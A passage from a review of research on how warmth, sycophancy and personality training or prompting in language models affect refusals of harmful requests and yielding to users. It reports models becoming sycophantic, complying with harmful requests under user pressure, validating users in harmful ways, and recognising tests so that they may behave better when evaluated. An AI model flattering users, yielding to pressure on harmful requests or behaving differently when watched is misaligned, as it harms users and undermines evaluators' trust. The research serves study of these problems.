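Training on sympathetic conversations appears to have greatly weakened refusals in three of the models. The Llama model refused almost nothing even before this training. But empathy may not be the cause. Cheung and Yang cite earlier work in which training on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened refusals, and they didn't train a comparison group on equally ordinary but unsympathetic conversations, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their cold replies. The two studies also used different harmful requests and mostly different models, so their results on refusals don't directly contradict each other.

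The results for disagreeable users are more surprising. If we treat the answers before and after training as independent samples, the margin of error on a difference is about 8 points, so chance could explain the improvements in Qwen and SmolLM3 but not those in Mistral and Llama. However, the Llama figure is probably too favourable. Cheung and Yang chose disagreeable users because this data gave the best result of ten personality types in a pilot on Llama with the same requests.

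In a further experiment, Cheung and Yang rewrote only the users' messages to be disagreeable, which made the models safer but no warmer. When they also rewrote the assistant's replies to be warm and calming, all four models became warmer than before training, and both measures of harmful output improved in all four. The assistant in these conversations stays kind to a user who is trying to push it around, but it doesn't yield. Training may therefore be able to separate holding back anger from yielding, which the NEO's compliance scale combines into one score.

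Cheung and Yang explain the improvement in terms of directions in the model's activations. If training moves the activations a distance d along the direction for warmth, it also moves them d × cos θ along the direction for complying with harmful requests, where θ is the angle between the two. The closer the directions are to a right angle, the less training for warmth increases harmful compliance. Their measurements suggest that the calming replies made the two directions less aligned, but they call the evidence exploratory.

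Some of the improved refusals may be soft. The paper's example of a warm refusal apologises, asks what the user has in mind and offers to help once the user explains, which sets only a weak limit. One of the two harm measures also counts any response as harmful unless it contains the wording of a refusal. The experiments cover harmful requests and a warm tone, so they don't show whether the same models also became less willing to agree with false beliefs.

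### Training on sycophancy itself

Warmth training changes sycophancy only as a side effect, but Wang and colleagues changed it directly in three Qwen3.5 base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants. They had each model answer 1,400 prompts twice, once sycophantically and once independently. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal feature whose activity was most elevated in the sycophantic answers relative to the independent ones. Strengthening this feature in the smallest model turned 87.7% of its independent answers sycophantic, and suppressing it turned 57.4% of its sycophantic answers objective.

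They then trained the models on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some versions, they also added the feature's direction to the activations throughout training. This pushed the models toward the sycophantic replies, so their weights needed to change less to reproduce them. Once the researchers stopped adding the direction, the models were less sycophantic than after ordinary training on the same replies. In the largest model, the rate of flattering or validating answers was 62% lower. Subtracting a modest amount of the direction instead left the models more sycophantic.

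Reducing sycophancy did little to increase direct refusals. They became only 2.1% more frequent (in relative terms) in the largest model, and less frequent in the smallest. Adding randomly chosen features could improve refusals just as much. This is evidence against the idea that models answer harmful requests out of eagerness to please, at least when the user simply asks. The evidence is stronger because Wang and colleagues included harmful requests among the seven kinds of prompt they used to find the feature, so the feature may itself have partly represented giving harmful help. Even so, reducing sycophancy didn't reliably increase refusals. Politeness would explain why refusals became less frequent in the smallest model, but not why they became slightly more frequent in the largest.

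When Wang and colleagues added a fixed sentence to the same requests, urging the model to comply, ordinary training on sycophantic replies now weakened refusals substantially. The versions trained with the added feature refused more often than the ordinary ones, by 22.2% in the middle-sized model and 41.1% in the largest, again in relative terms. This recovered about 95% of the largest model's drop in refusals. In percentage points, the largest model's gain was 4.9 times as large with the sentence as without it.

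Compliance explains the combination of flattering users and refusing to do harm better than the other traits. A plain request tests whether a model will help with harm, while a request with added pressure also tests whether it gives in to the person asking. Someone who gives in easily may throw away a swindler's letter but hand over the money when the swindler comes to the door. Developers therefore need to test an assistant with users who insist to find out whether sycophancy has weakened its limits.

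The size of the recovery may be overstated, because the researchers selected which trained versions to report for the pressure test and the smallest model needed a revised method. They also used only one form of pressure. The most important limitation is that all the models they compared had learned from sycophantic replies, and the better ones weren't necessarily less sycophantic than before any training. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training makes a model more sycophantic to different degrees. Making an ordinary assistant less sycophantic than it already is could have different side effects.

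Training on personality can also affect refusals. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes training a model on personality statements instead of harmful requests. The training was adversarial, meaning that it taught the model to withstand deliberate attempts to disturb it. In one version, harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, succeeded only 4% of the time. This version left out the training prompt's usual sentence telling the model it could decline questions incompatible with its values, so the model hadn't simply copied a refusal from the prompt. The result suggests some connection between how a model describes itself and what it refuses to do, but it doesn't identify the trait responsible. Personality questionnaires contain statements about exploiting and attacking people, so a model trained on them may learn something about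 harm even if it never sees a harmful request.

### Spread to other deceit

If assistants flatter out of something like insincerity, training them to be more sycophantic should also make them lie more. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports a test of this on models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen families. After training on sycophantic data, the models received harmful requests, questions that invite common falsehoods, open-ended questions about their wishes, and tasks that measure willingness to lie about facts. On every measure, bad behaviour increased by less than 5 percentage points.

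The effects of training can spread further than this. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express disturbing views on unrelated subjects. Sycophancy seems to stay more contained. Consistent with this, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites findings that the direction for sycophancy inside models is independent of the direction for truthfulness.

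Two things weaken this evidence. The sycophantic training also made the models better at recognising that they were being tested, and this effect was statistically significant in three of the four. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user, so the small increases may understate the spread. The lying tasks may also test the wrong kind of deceit. People low in sincerity and straightforwardness deceive others to get something, but a model asked to lie about a plain fact has nothing obvious to gain. A better test would reward the model for a false report, such as claiming to have checked a calculation it never ran, and compare versions trained to be more and less sycophantic.

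### Prompts that set a personality

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, changed traits by prompt instead of by training. Each prompt described a character with a list of adjectives, all at the extreme. One test measured how often the model abandoned its answers to factual questions when challenged. In another, the model judged everyday moral situations. The table averages the published scores of five models.

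| Character in the prompt | Abandoned its answer when challenged | Right on everyday moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 68% |
| Highly agreeable | 58% | 68% |
| Highly disagreeable | 21% | 41% |
| Very low in openness | 23% | 64% |

Disagreeable characters gave in much less, and their moral judgement was far worse. This fits the politeness prediction but is weak support for it, because the disagreeable prompt lowers every facet of agreeableness at once. The prompt describes the character as extremely immoral, dishonest, selfish and unsympathetic as well as extremely uncooperative. A model that follows it will give worse answers to moral questions whether or not its yielding and its morality are connected.

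The characters low in openness gave in almost as rarely as the disagreeable ones but lost only about 4 points on the moral questions, so a model can yield much less often with little loss of moral judgement. However, they weren't better at judging when to hold firm. With the low-openness prompt, Llama 3 70B's score on a test of common falsehoods fell from 71.5% to 51.0%, which suggests the characters were simply stubborn. They also differed from the people in the Bern experiment, where more open people tended to conform less.

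The results behind the averages vary widely. Without an assigned character, Llama 3 8B abandoned 92% of its answers and GPT-4.1 fewer than 10%. An agreeable prompt raised GPT-4.1's figure to 16%, but prompts for high and low extraversion raised it to 18% and 17%, so agreeableness had no special influence on that model. Conscientiousness mattered most. When GPT-4.1 was prompted to play a careless and irresponsible character, it abandoned its answer 99% of the time. An assistant's readiness to drop a correct answer may therefore depend as much on how seriously it takes the task as on how it treats the user.

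Prompting a model for one trait can also change others. When Fitz and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be disagreeable, its questionnaire score for conscientiousness fell from 4.05 to 2.68 out of 5. None of their tests measured refusals, and a model can label an act as wrong and still help a user do it.

### Developers' targets and the GPT-4o update

Developers already choose traits for their assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI has described its aim as models that are "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic has spoken of a "warm relationship" with users. An older formula, used by much of the field, is "helpful, honest and harmless". In personality terms, these descriptions correspond to altruism (helpful), tender-mindedness (empathetic), and perhaps some extraversion (engaging). "Honest" covers straightforwardness, and it could also cover candour if developers take it to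 include telling unwelcome truths. None of these terms describes compliance, but the warmth experiments suggest that an assistant can acquire some along with empathy.

Ibrahim and colleagues regard the withdrawn GPT-4o update, which changed the chatbot's personality, as an example of the same problem in a product already in use. The episode can't show which of the four predictions is correct, because a product update can change warmth, praise and yielding all at once.

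According to Cheung and Yang, OpenAI faced several lawsuits in late 2025 alleging that ChatGPT's accommodating answers had encouraged users' suicidal thoughts. The alleged harm comes from validation itself, so a test that counts refusals of plainly harmful requests could miss it even if the model refused every one.

As a remedy, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on disagreement that is "warm but honest", such as the replies of skilled therapists. This would teach candour directly instead of reducing warmth and hoping candour follows. They leave open whether a model trained this way would be both warm and honest. The FIGS results are a reason to measure both, because the instruction that made GPT-6 Astra put accuracy first also made it worse at attending to what users had said about their feelings.
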